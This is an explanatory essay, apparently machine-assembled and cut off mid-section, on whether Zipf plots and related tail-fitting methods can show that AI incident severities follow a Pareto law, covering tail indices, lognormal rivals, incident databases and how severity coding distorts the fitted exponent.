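# Can Zipf and mean-excess plots support claims that AI incident severities follow a heavy-tailed Pareto law?

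## What a Pareto tail is and what the claim asserts

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Its severity is the size of that harm in a stated unit, such as deaths, people harmed or dollars. Many quantities stay close to a typical value. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives the example of human height, where the tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. City sizes vary far more, and the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. Disaster losses often vary more like city sizes than like heights, and some people expect the same of losses from AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, warns that a few rare and very large losses could dominate the total.

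A Pareto law is a precise version of that expectation. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto, the economist who used it to describe the distribution of wealth. Two graphs provide quick checks for it. A Zipf plot shows the share of incidents more severe than each value, on logarithmic axes, and a Pareto tail appears as a straight falling line. A mean-excess plot shows how far, on average, the observations above each threshold exceed it, and a Pareto tail with a finite mean appears as a straight rising line. Data with a different tail can produce nearly the same lines, so it matters exactly what the Pareto claim adds to weaker claims.

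### The survival function and the tail index

The survival function, S(x), is the probability that an incident's severity exceeds x. If 3 incidents in 100 cost more than $1 million, then S($1 million) is 0.03. A severity has a Pareto distribution if, for every x above some smallest value u,

S(x) = (u / x)^alpha

The exponent alpha, or tail index, determines how quickly incidents become rarer as severity increases, and a smaller alpha means a heavier tail. Incidents above $10 million are a tenth as common as incidents above $1 million if alpha is 1, and a hundredth as common if alpha is 2. The ratio is the same for any other tenfold increase, such as from $1 billion to $10 billion, and Newman proves that only a power law has this property. *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (Hu, 2026) cites American estimates of alpha of about 1.5 for household wealth and about 3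 for household consumption.

Few real quantities follow the formula at small values, so Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, apply it only above a minimum value u and speak of a power-law tail. S(x) is then the share of incidents above u that also exceed x. Mathematicians define a Pareto tail by a limit in which S(x) multiplied by x^alpha approaches a positive constant as x goes to infinity. No finite dataset reaches that limit, so Clauset and colleagues hold that data can at most be consistent with a power law, and that an analyst can sometimes also rule out particular competitors.

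The tail index also determines whether the mean and variance are finite. When alpha is above 1, the mean of a Pareto quantity is u × alpha / (alpha − 1), which is three times the threshold when alpha is 1.5 and eleven times when alpha is 1.1. The mean is infinite when alpha is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite when alpha is 2 or less.

Real harms have a finite mean, since the world's population bounds deaths and its wealth bounds losses. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, raise this objection to infinite-mean models and answer that such models often fit observed losses better than finite-mean ones, and that sample averages need not stabilize as data accumulate. Capping the model at some maximum makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on the cap. With alpha at 0.7, a cap at 1,000 times the threshold gives a mean of 24 times the threshold,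 and a cap at a million times the threshold gives 208. So it seems best to treat an infinite mean as a warning that the average of past incidents is a poor guide to the average of future ones.

### Three notations for one exponent

Some authors report the exponent of the probability density instead of the survival function. The density is the rate at which S(x) falls, so its exponent is alpha plus 1. For example, Newman generated a million artificial numbers with a density exponent of 2.5, and their survival function fell with an exponent of 1.5. Work on extreme values usually reports a shape parameter, xi, equal to 1 divided by alpha.

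| | Tail index (alpha) | Density exponent (alpha + 1) | Shape parameter (xi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newman's artificial data | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Variance is infinite | 2 or less | 3 or less | 0.5 or more |
| Mean is infinite | 1 or less | 2 or less | 1 or more |

Many papers, including Newman's and that of Clauset and colleagues, use the letter alpha for the density exponent. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) uses it for both that exponent and the tail index in its introduction. This makes the two easy to confuse. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted a density exponent of 2.4 to deaths per attack, which is a tail index of 1.4. Someone who took 2.4 for the tail index would wrongly think the variance is finite. They would also expect attacks with more than ten times a given death toll to be 250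 times rarer than attacks above that toll, when the fitted figure is 25.

### The rival tails and the generalized Pareto distribution

The exponential distribution has S(x) = exp(−x / m), where m is the mean, and its tail is thin. With a mean of 1, the chance of exceeding 10 is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of exceeding 20 is about 1 in 485 million. For a Pareto distribution with a threshold of 1 and an alpha of 1.5, the same chances are about 1 in 32 and 1 in 89.

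A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential, though usage varies. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives both this definition and a narrower one that includes only power laws, then lists the lognormal as a prominent heavy-tailed distribution. The lognormal is heavy-tailed only under the wider definition.

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, with mean mu and standard deviation sigma. Multiplying many independent factors together tends to produce a lognormal, and harm from AI incidents could arise this way, as the number of users exposed, times the fraction who act on a bad output, times the harm to each. The far tail of the density behaves like exp(−(ln x)² / 2 sigma²) / x. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) points out that this tail decays more slowly than any exponential and gets heavier as sigma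 grows. All the moments are still finite. *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) explains that people mistake the lognormal for a Pareto because its tail looks like a Pareto tail whose exponent gradually increases, though it eventually falls faster than any Pareto. Actuaries routinely use both, the lognormal for motor insurance and the Pareto for fire claims.

The generalized Pareto distribution, or GPD, covers several tails in one formula. For the amount y by which a severity exceeds a threshold,

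S(y) = (1 + xi × y / beta)^(−1 / xi)

where beta sets the scale. A positive xi gives a Pareto tail with alpha equal to 1 / xi. At xi = 0 the formula becomes the exponential with mean beta, and a negative xi gives a distribution with a largest possible value.

Analysts fit this family to large losses because of the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which goes back to *Residual Life Time at Great Age* (Balkema and de Haan, 1974) and *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (Pickands, 1975). For a very wide class of distributions, the distribution of excesses over a threshold (the amounts by which values exceed it) approaches a GPD as the threshold rises. An analyst can therefore model large incidents without knowing how small ones are distributed, provided the incidents come from one common distribution.

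The theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be or imply that xi is positive. Ghosh and Resnick (2014), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, explain that a positive xi is equivalent to a power-law tail. The lognormal has no power-law tail, so its xi is zero in the limit. But it approaches that limit very slowly, so a GPD fitted to a lognormal sample of realistic size can easily return a clearly positive xi. A good GPD fit is therefore weak evidence for a Pareto tail.

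### Concentration, heaviness and the Pareto form

People who call AI harms "heavy-tailed" or "Pareto" may mean any of three things, and the evidence they need differs a great deal.

The weakest claim is that harm is concentrated in a few incidents, as in the familiar 80-20 rule. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) reports that a Pareto distribution satisfies this rule exactly when its density exponent is 2.16, which is a tail index of 1.16. But a lognormal with a sigma of 1.68 also puts 80% of the harm in the top 20% of incidents, and even under an exponential the top fifth accounts for 52%. A concentration figure describes how the total harm is divided, and distributions with very different tails can have the same figure.

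A stronger claim, which does affect planning, is that the tail is heavier than exponential. For both the lognormal and the Pareto, the chance that n incidents together exceed some very large total is close to n times the chance that a given incident exceeds it alone. One incident would then usually account for most of the total severity in a catastrophic year. Evidence that the tail is heavier than exponential does not rule out the lognormal or the stretched exponential, whose survival function falls as exp(−x^β) with 0 < β < 1.

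The Pareto claim is that severities above a stated threshold follow a power law with a stated alpha. This means that above the threshold, each doubling of severity reduces the share of incidents at least that severe by the same factor, including at sizes nobody has yet observed. Hu, writing about wealth, distinguishes using a fitted index to describe the observed range from using it to extrapolate beyond that range or to calibrate a model, and requires more than a good fit for the last two uses. The same standard seems right for incident data.

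### How far the tails diverge beyond the data

Suppose 1,000 losses come from a lognormal distribution with a median of $1,000 and a sigma of 2. One loss in ten exceeds about $13,000, and one in a thousand exceeds about $483,000, which is roughly where the largest of the 1,000 should fall. A Pareto tail through those same two points has an alpha of 1.27. Halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at $79,000, the lognormal predicts 14 larger losses and the Pareto predicts 10, a difference that chance alone often produces.

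The probability that an incident causes a loss of at least $48 million, 100 times the largest loss, is about 1 in 350,000 under the Pareto and 1 in 29 million under the lognormal, a factor of about 80. Over the next 100,000 incidents, the chance of at least one loss that large is 25% under the Pareto and about a third of 1% under the lognormal. On logarithmic axes, the Pareto line has a constant slope of 1.27, while the lognormal curve steepens from 0.88 at $13,000 to 1.68 at $483,000 and 2.78 at $48 million.

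The two models give similar averages for losses above $13,000, about $60,000 under the Pareto and $56,000 under the lognormal. In this example, someone who only wants an average might not care which model is right. But a sample average is less reliable under the Pareto, which has infinite variance here. Halving its typical error takes about 25 times as many incidents when alpha is 1.27, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite. The largest loss also keeps growing as incidents accumulate, roughly in proportion to n^(1/alpha) for n incidents, so ten times as many incidents would bring a largest loss about six times as big.

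Insurers need to know how much capital to hold. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* explains that reinsurers usually take over the tail risk for a negotiated premium, so somebody has to price that risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that, at the same expected loss, a higher variance requires a much larger capital buffer. If alpha is 1 or less, expected shortfall, a standard capital measure that averages the losses beyond a chosen percentile, becomes infinite. Pooling also stops helping. Chen and Wang report that spreading a fixed exposure over several independent Pareto losses of this kind raises the probability of exceeding any given large loss. Insurers therefore need to know whether alpha is 0.9 or 1.1, but an estimate from 100 incidents above the threshold has a standard error of about 0.1.

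Forecasts of unprecedented events depend most directly on the form of the tail. Clauset and Woodard studied 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. They excluded the September 11, 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by the count they used, and fitted three tails to the remaining attacks with at least ten deaths. Their tests could not distinguish between the three fits. The estimated probability of at least one attack that large over the period was 30% under the power law, 19% under the stretched exponential and 11% under the lognormal. All three figures support their conclusion that the attack was not a statistical outlier, so the choice of tail hardly mattered for that purpose.

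The choice between the power law and the lognormal mattered more for forecasting. At about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the forecast probability of such an event in 2012 to 2021 was 46% under the power law and 19% under the lognormal. The event was only about five and a half times as deadly as the next largest. Per attack, it was three times as likely under the power law as under the lognormal, close to the ratio for the invented losses at the same multiple of their maximum. At 100 times that maximum, the ratio for the invented losses was 80.

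## Choosing a severity measure that a tail can be fitted to

Clauset and Woodard could fit three tail models to terrorist attacks because the record of each attack included a number of deaths. Records of AI incidents seldom include a comparable count. Most describe the harm in words or give it a label such as "minor" or "severe", which an analyst has to convert into a number before a tail index is meaningful. The choice of numbers can determine the value of alpha.

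### What the incident databases record about harm

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, a public archive of news reports and other accounts of harm from AI. Its incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, and the editors do not try to settle every factual claim.

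Annotators from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, labeled about a hundred of these incidents. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* labels, 46 incidents are negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, with 16 unclear. "Severe" applies when a few people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so a fatal crash and a near miss can have the same label. The labels record whether anyone died, which is marked true for 8 incidents, but not how many people died. CSET's later *Adding structure to AI Harm* leaves severity to future versions of its framework, and the AI Incident Database's later *CSETv1 Charts* cover matters such as sector and autonomy but not the amount of harm.

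The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the same archive. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. A language model rates each incident in 13 categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* includes incidents with no reported harm of a given type in the negligible level, so a count of negligible financial harms is not a count of small losses.

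*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tool assigned these ratings when there were ten categories. The tool sent each incident to Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in two calls. In the first, the model summarized the reports, identified the harms and classified the risk. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm from that structured information alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human reader's, and that this happened more often for qualitative harms than for countable ones.

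The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says, based on a study it has not yet published, that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. That standard may be easy to meet, since *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings because the reports are incomplete.

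The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger monitor based on news articles, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It listed about 18,935 entries in November 2026, but these include hazards, which are events that could lead to harm but haven't yet. Entries show types of harm and affected groups but have no field for an amount. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model generates the details, including a severity, from three articles when the entry is first added. Losses that emerge months later would therefore be missing.

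Extracting numbers from the text of these entries would be risky. One November entry concerns a fraudster who used ChatGPT in a fake £154 million takeover bid, but that figure is the size of the bid, not a loss. Another reports a forecast that AI may eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years. A program that took the largest figure in each entry would produce a very long tail, made up partly of figures that don't measure harm that occurred.

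AIAAIC is an independent repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Its contributors present a detailed classification of harms in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024). But Vei and colleagues, who used AIAAIC's data, chose ranked severities because numerical scores are scarce and often arbitrary. Pooling AIAAIC with the AI Incident Database would not solve this, since *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) finds that the two differ in structure and level of detail.

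CSET's hand labels have a field for total financial cost, if reported, and the Tracker's data export has fields for numbers of people. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) mentions the Tracker's fields but doesn't report how many incidents have an entry. Anyone planning a tail fit with either source would have to count the filled entries first. A blank may mean that nobody was harmed or that no journalist had a figure, so blanks should not all be treated as zeros.

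### How the coding determines the tail index

Because so few numbers are available, an analyst might assign a value to each severity label and plot the values. Some changes of scale leave the tail index, alpha, unchanged. If a severity X has a Pareto tail above u, multiplying every value by a positive constant c moves the threshold to c × u but doesn't change alpha. Losses therefore have the same tail index in dollars as in euros at a fixed exchange rate.

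Raising severities to a power does change it. Let Y = X^p for some positive p. Y exceeds y exactly when X exceeds y^(1/p), so

P(Y > y) = (u / y^(1/p))^alpha = (u^p / y)^(alpha / p)

If a severity measure X has a Pareto tail with index alpha, then Y = X^p, with p > 0, also has a Pareto tail, but its index is alpha / p. Suppose the number of people harmed has an alpha of 2 and the cost of an incident grows as the square of that number. Cost then has an alpha of 1, so the mean number of people harmed is finite but the mean cost of the same incidents is infinite.

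An exponential change of scale has a larger effect, because it can produce a Pareto tail from a thin one. Let E be an exponential variable with mean m. For y of at least 1,

P(e^E > y) = P(E > ln y) = exp(−ln y / m) = y^(−1 / m)

This is a Pareto distribution with a threshold of 1 and a tail index of 1 / m. Earthquake magnitudes, for example, are roughly exponential. An earthquake one unit larger is about a tenth as common and releases about 32 times as much energy, so the energy released is roughly Pareto, with a tail index of about 0.67. Seismologists can defend that conversion because they can measure the energy, but nobody has measured how much worse a "severe" AI incident is than a "moderate" one.

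Suppose a database has four severity levels, with 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 incidents at or above each successive level. If each level is scored as ten times as severe as the one below, every tenfold increase in severity leaves a tenth as many incidents, and the Zipf plot is a straight line with an alpha of 1. If each level is scored as a hundred times as severe as the one below, the same tenfold drop in incidents takes a hundredfold increase in severity, so the line is still straight but alpha is 0.5.

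| Value of each level | Codes | Tail index (alpha) | Pareto with this alpha | Worst incident's share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the last | 1, 3, 9, 27 | 2.10 | Finite mean and variance | 2% |
| 5 times the last | 1, 5, 25, 125 | 1.43 | Finite mean, infinite variance | 7% |
| 10 times the last | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 1.00 | Infinite mean | 27% |
| 100 times the last | 1, 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 | 0.50 | Infinite mean | 91% |

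No plot or statistical test can show which of these rows is right, because the incidents and their ratings are identical in all of them. Coding the levels as 1, 2, 3 and 4 is no more neutral, because equal steps are also an assumption about how much worse each level is. With this coding, the Zipf plot bends downward, with slopes of 3.3, 5.7 and 8.0 between successive points, and an analyst would probably conclude that the tail is thin.

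An analyst can get a straight line even when the counts don't drop by a regular factor of ten, as they did in this example. If N₁ incidents are at or above the lowest level and Nⱼ are at or above level j, coding level j as (N₁ / Nⱼ)^(1 / alpha) puts every point on a line with whatever alpha the analyst chooses. Few people would do this deliberately, but someone who tries several plausible sets of codes and keeps the one with the straightest plot is doing a milder version of it.

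### A severity analysis of autonomous vehicles

One published set of weights shows how much such choices matter. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The ratings they used classed 33 incidents as negligible, 39 as minor, 3 as substantial and none as severe, so 96% were in the lowest two levels. They gave the four levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, loosely following KABCO, a scale American road-safety agencies use to grade crash injuries.

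They aimed to compare trends and did not fit a tail. The monthly number of incidents showed no trend (p = 0.775), while the weighted total showed a weak upward one (p = 0.078). The three substantial incidents make up 17% of the weighted total, but would make up 67% if each had a weight of 100 instead of 10.

A Zipf plot of the same counts could add little, because its slope depends on the numbers used to code the severity levels. There are 75 incidents at or above negligible, 42 at or above minor and 3 at substantial. With the published weights, the slope is about 0.5 between the first two points and 2.2 between the last two. Codes of 1, 1.8 and 25 would give a straight line with an alpha of 1, and codes of 1, 1.3 and 5 would give one with an alpha of 2, but three points are too few to support either value.

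Abraham and colleagues point out that the ratings were also a poor guide to physical harm. The ratings came from a field for national-security impact, where neither the Tesla Autopilot death of May 2016 nor the death caused by an Uber test vehicle in March 2018 counts as severe. The three incidents rated substantial were a navigation app's handling of a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise vehicle that dragged a pedestrian. The low share of severe ratings is therefore not evidence that the harm from crashes has a thin tail. Abraham and colleagues recommend that future records use an established injury scale, which would at least rank deaths above injuries.

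Better ratings would still not record the sizes of the largest incidents, which a tail fit depends on. The top level of a rating scale has no upper limit, so an incident that costs $2 billion and one that costs $200 billion can get the same label.

Rating errors also tend to make a tail look heavier. Lower levels contain many more incidents, so more incidents can be moved up by mistake than down. In the invented database, if the classifier rated 2 of the 90 second-level incidents two levels too high, the number at the top level would rise from 1 to 3.

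Levels with numerical boundaries are more useful. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its scale as adding quantifiable criteria to CSET's categories. If a category's levels correspond to dollar ranges, the counts are grouped data, and an analyst can fit a tail to them without inventing numerical codes for the levels. But five levels have only four boundaries between them, and the analyst needs at least three above the threshold to check whether the line is straight. The result would also apply only to that category.

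### What concentration indices on ratings measure

Giudici and colleagues avoid assigning values to the levels. They used the Tracker export of 10 June 2026, with 1,498 incidents. Each incident had ratings from 0 to 5 on ten dimensions of harm, with a separate rating for each of three pathways (direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description). That makes 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in all. They treat the ratings as ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 by an unknown amount.

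The first measure, a score called AIH, rises as more incidents receive high ratings. Among direct harms, malicious content scored highest at 0.359 and environmental harm lowest at 0.250. Direct financial harm scored 0.306, with 1,166 incidents rated 1 and only 10 rated 5.

They then calculated two indices related to the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. For each kind of harm, they counted the incidents in a table with a row for each level from 1 to 5 and a column for each pathway. The indices measure how unequal the rows are. On one index, environmental harm now ranked highest, at 0.461, and malicious content ranked lowest, at 0.359.

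The order reversed because these indices measure how incidents are distributed over the levels, not how harm is distributed over incidents. If every incident were at the same level in all three pathways, the formula would give 0.462, which is almost exactly the environmental figure. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* explains that the environmental figure is so high because only one incident has a direct environmental rating above 1. Environmental harm came first because nearly every incident did negligible environmental damage. The index would be the same if nearly every incident had been catastrophic, because swapping the table's rows does not change it.

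Giudici and colleagues warn that higher values do not by themselves indicate greater severity. They still suggest that the highest-ranking categories may deserve a closer look when setting priorities. This suggestion seems hard to justify for a category with almost no recorded harm.

None of these figures can be converted into a tail index. AIH and the Gini-type indices use only the order of the levels or the number of incidents at each level, so they stay the same whether each level is three times or a hundred times as severe as the last. But the tail index, alpha, is 2.10 in the first case and 0.50 in the second.

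### Adding unlike harms into one score

A single incident can kill someone, cost money and violate people's rights. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists financial loss and the number of people affected among the quantifiable aspects of harm, and reputational damage among those harder to quantify. Combining different kinds of harm into one score requires weighting them against each other, and the choice of weights is partly a moral judgment.

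Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this "implicit commensuration", meaning that people who put different kinds of harm on a shared scale treat them as comparable without arguing that they are. They tested rules for escalating AI incidents on ten cases. Sexualized deepfakes made with the Grok chatbot and psychological harm to chatbot users both reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, although regulators had treated both as severe. The framework had no way to combine several level 3 ratings into a higher one.

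One of the Tracker's charts uses each incident's highest rating in any category. This avoids adding ratings but still compares them across categories, and Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally bad in different categories. The highest rating also depends on how many categories there are. When the Tracker went from 10 categories to 13, an incident's highest rating could rise but not fall, even if nothing else about the incident had changed.

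Laws sometimes list different kinds of harm together. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, has one threshold of over 50 people killed or seriously injured and another of over $1 billion in property damage. Treating the two as equivalent would value each death or serious injury at $20 million. The law does not equate them, and a different pair of thresholds would imply a different value.

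The dollar value assigned to each death affects the fitted tail. Suppose half of all incidents are fatal, with deaths following a Pareto distribution with a threshold of 1 and an alpha of 2. The other half cause only financial losses, which follow a Pareto distribution with a threshold of $1 million and an alpha of 1. If each death counts as $10 million, the Zipf plot of the combined score has a slope of 1.5 at $100 million, and financial incidents make up most of the scores beyond that point. If each death counts as $30 million, the slope there is 1.9, and financial incidents become the majority only above $900 million.

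Far enough out, both versions have an alpha of 1 because the heavier tail dominates at any price. But a sample of 1,000 incidents would contain only about ten scores above $100 million at the lower price, and about one above $900 million at the higher price. An analyst would be estimating a mixture of two tails, in proportions that depend on the price assigned to a death. Fitting deaths and dollars separately gives two results that people can interpret without agreeing on that price.

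### What a usable measure needs

A severity measure must at least record the amount of one kind of harm, on a scale where a value of ten means ten times as much harm as a value of one. Deaths, people injured and dollars lost all qualify. A five-level rating does not, and neither does the percentage of users affected, which cannot exceed 100 and so cannot have a Pareto tail. The number of press reports about an incident is a count, but it measures attention rather than harm.

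The amount must be harm that occurred. Near misses and worst cases matter for safety, but their sizes are estimates of what might have happened, so mixing them with recorded losses means fitting the tail partly to guesses. Companies and courts may document small losses to the dollar, while the figures for the largest losses come from journalists' round numbers. The same rules must therefore apply to small and large losses when deciding what counts, whose losses to include, which source to prefer, and where one incident ends and the next begins.

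Analysts need to keep missing severity values separate from zeros and report the share of incidents with a usable figure alongside any result. If 60 of 1,600 incidents have a dollar figure, the fit describes only those 60, which are probably not typical because large losses are more likely to get a published estimate.

The measure also has to take enough different values. CSET's labels mark only 8 incidents as fatal, and if most fatal incidents kill one person, a death count has hardly any tail to fit. Money lost and people harmed look like better candidates because they can range over many powers of ten, though someone would have to collect the figures from the original reports.

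Finally, the analyst should choose the measure before drawing any plots and state it with the result, as in "Direct financial losses above $1 million have a tail index of 1.2." Other people can't check a claim that "AI incident severity has a tail index of 1.2" because the index depends on the measure, and squaring the same losses would make it 0.6.

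## Drawing and reading a Zipf plot

A Zipf plot of losses or death counts is easy to draw but harder to interpret, because the part of the plot that would distinguish a Pareto tail from a lognormal one usually contains the fewest points.

### Constructing the plot

The analyst sorts the n severities from largest to smallest and gives the largest rank 1. The share of incidents at least as severe as the one with rank i is then i / n. The Zipf plot shows this share, called the empirical survival function, against severity, with both axes logarithmic. If the share counted only more severe incidents, it would be zero for the largest one, which could not be plotted because zero has no logarithm.

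Suppose ten losses, in millions of dollars, are 30, 12, 8, 5, 5, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The plot has seven points:

| Loss ($ million) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses at least this large | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Share plotted | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If severities have a Pareto tail above u, then S(x) = S(u) × (u / x)^alpha for every x above u. Taking logarithms gives

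ln S(x) = [ln S(u) + alpha × ln u] − alpha × ln x

The bracket is a constant, so the points should fall along a straight line with slope −alpha. Incidents below u may follow any curve. If severities are instead exponential with mean m, ln S(x) and the local slope both equal −x / m, so the slope steepens from −1 at the mean to −10 at ten times the mean. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) shows both shapes, then plots the market values of the 500 largest companies on a 2021 Forbes list, which look consistent with a Pareto tail.

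Some authors plot severity against rank instead. *Complex systems approach to natural language* explains that this rank-size plot contains the same information. Its axes are swapped, however, so its slope is −1 / alpha, and a slope of −0.5 means an alpha of 2.

### Ties, rounding and bins

Tied values need only one point, plotted at the share of incidents at least that large. Plotting each of the three $2 million losses at its own rank would produce a vertical column. Journalists report round numbers, which creates many such ties, so the plot drops in steps at $1 million, $5 million and $10 million that are unrelated to the tail.

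Death counts cause a related problem because they are whole numbers. Clauset and colleagues suggest treating them as continuous values rounded to the nearest integer, so "at least x deaths" means a continuous value above x − 0.5. Under this treatment, a true Pareto tail looks curved at its left end. If the continuous values have an alpha of 1.5, for example, the slope is −2.4 between 1 and 2 deaths but −1.6 between 10 and 20. Plotting each count at x − 0.5 straightens the tail.

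The right end of the plot is noisy. The largest of n incidents always appears at a share of 1 / n, but the true probability of exceeding it ranges from about 0.05 / n to 3 / n across the middle 90% of samples, a factor of almost 60. For the tenth-largest incident, the factor is about three.

Logarithmic binning reduces this noise. The analyst divides the severity axis into bins that widen by a constant factor, such as 2, and averages the points in each bin. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* leaves the choice of factor to trial and error, since wide bins can erase a real bend and narrow ones leave the noise in place. Trying several factors gives the analyst another way to get a straight line by accident. An averaged point also looks the same whether it represents 300 incidents or two. The survival function doesn't need bins, so it seems better to plot every value and accept the noise.

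A histogram on logarithmic axes gives a much worse estimate of the tail index than a Zipf plot does. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values with a tail index of 1.5 and fitted straight lines to them in several ways. Lines through histograms gave tail indices between 0.2 and 0.5, while lines through the ranked points of a Zipf plot gave 1.49 for continuous values and 1.57 for whole numbers.

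### Why a lognormal looks straight

For a lognormal, the local slope of the survival curve is −h(z) / sigma, where z = (ln x − mu) / sigma and h(z) is the standard normal density at z divided by the probability of exceeding z. Since h keeps rising, the curve keeps steepening. With mu = 0 and sigma = 1:

| Severity x | Local slope | Expected number above x in a sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.3 | 122 |
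| 5 | −2.0 | 27 |
| 10 | −2.6 | 5 |

The slope doubles between 2 and 10, but only about five points lie beyond 10, where the bend would show. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* simulates a sample of this kind that could be mistaken for Pareto above 2. In a sample of 10,000, more than 100 points would lie above 10, and the bend would be easy to see.

According to *A classification of natural and social distributions Part one* (2015), Perline, who in 2005 disputed how common power laws are, called a distribution a "false power law" if only a highly truncated part of it resembles one. The typical example is the upper tail of a lognormal.

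A larger sigma makes the plot bend more gradually. Cubing every value in the sample raises sigma from 1 to 3, and the points that lay between 2 and 10 now lie between 8 and 1,000. Over that range, the slope steepens from −0.4 to −0.9, so it changes far less with each tenfold increase in severity. But cubing doesn't change the ranks, and still only about five points lie beyond the point where the slope has doubled. Software that stretches the axes to fill the page would draw the same picture for both samples. A wide range of severities therefore doesn't make up for a shortage of large incidents.

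A narrow range is also a problem because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch, and because a factor-of-two error in a reported loss matters much more when the whole tail spans a factor of ten. A common rule of thumb is to look for a roughly straight line over at least two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) on both axes. On the vertical axis, that requires at least 100 incidents above the start of the line.

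Aschwanden and Scholkmann (2025), in *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality*, compared 64 fitted size distributions for phenomena such as earthquakes and solar flares. Tail indices ranged from about 0.5 to 3.3 in fits spanning less than three orders of magnitude, but clustered around 1 in longer fits. They conclude that fits over one or two orders of magnitude are unreliable. Part of this difference may arise because steep tails have short ranges, since 1,000 values with a tail index of 3.3 typically span only a factor of about eight. A fit over a short range is therefore weak evidence for a power law, but the short range itself isn't evidence against one.

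### Least-squares lines and R-squared

Many analysts fit the line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. They report the slope as alpha and cite R-squared, the share of the vertical variation the line accounts for, as evidence of a good fit.

R-squared is nearly useless here because the points always fall from left to right. In a large sample from the lognormal above, a line fitted to the values above 2 has an R-squared of about 0.98. Even an exponential gives about 0.92 for a line fitted to the values above its mean. Clauset and colleagues conclude that a low R-squared would be evidence against a power law, but that analysts rarely see one, whatever the true distribution.

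*Quantitative Methods in Finance* fits lines to its data by least squares, which it calls a poor method, before moving on to a better one. The line through the density has a slope of −2.875, which implies a tail index of about 1.9 and a finite mean. The line through the survival function gives a tail index of 0.73, which implies an infinite mean, yet the two fits have similar R-squared values of 0.91 and 0.93.

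The usual least-squares standard error is also wrong, because it assumes that the points vary independently around the line. Each point on a Zipf plot counts its own incident and all the more severe ones, so neighboring points tend to be too high or too low together. A long run of points close to a line is therefore much less informative than it looks.

The largest incidents also have high leverage, meaning they strongly affect the slope. In a Pareto sample of 122, the five largest points typically account for about 40% of the squared horizontal spread used to calculate the slope. These points also have the least certain true survival probabilities.

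Santos and Cajueiro (2024), in *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents*, defend least squares on related grounds. The usual alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the alpha that makes the data most probable and relies heavily on the smaller values. With 10,000 observations, the smallest fifth carry about 90% of the weight, and if the fit starts too low, the smallest values don't belong in it. In one simulation where the fit started at a tenth of the true threshold, every method was biased, but least squares was less biased than the others, except perhaps in very small samples. This is a decent argument for calculating alpha both ways, but it doesn't help determine whether the tail is Pareto.

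### Subtracting one half from the rank

Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *RANK-1/2*, correct two faults of the least-squares line. They regress ln(rank − 1/2), instead of ln(rank), on ln(severity). For a slope of −b, they use a standard error of b × √(2 / n), where n is now the number of points fitted.

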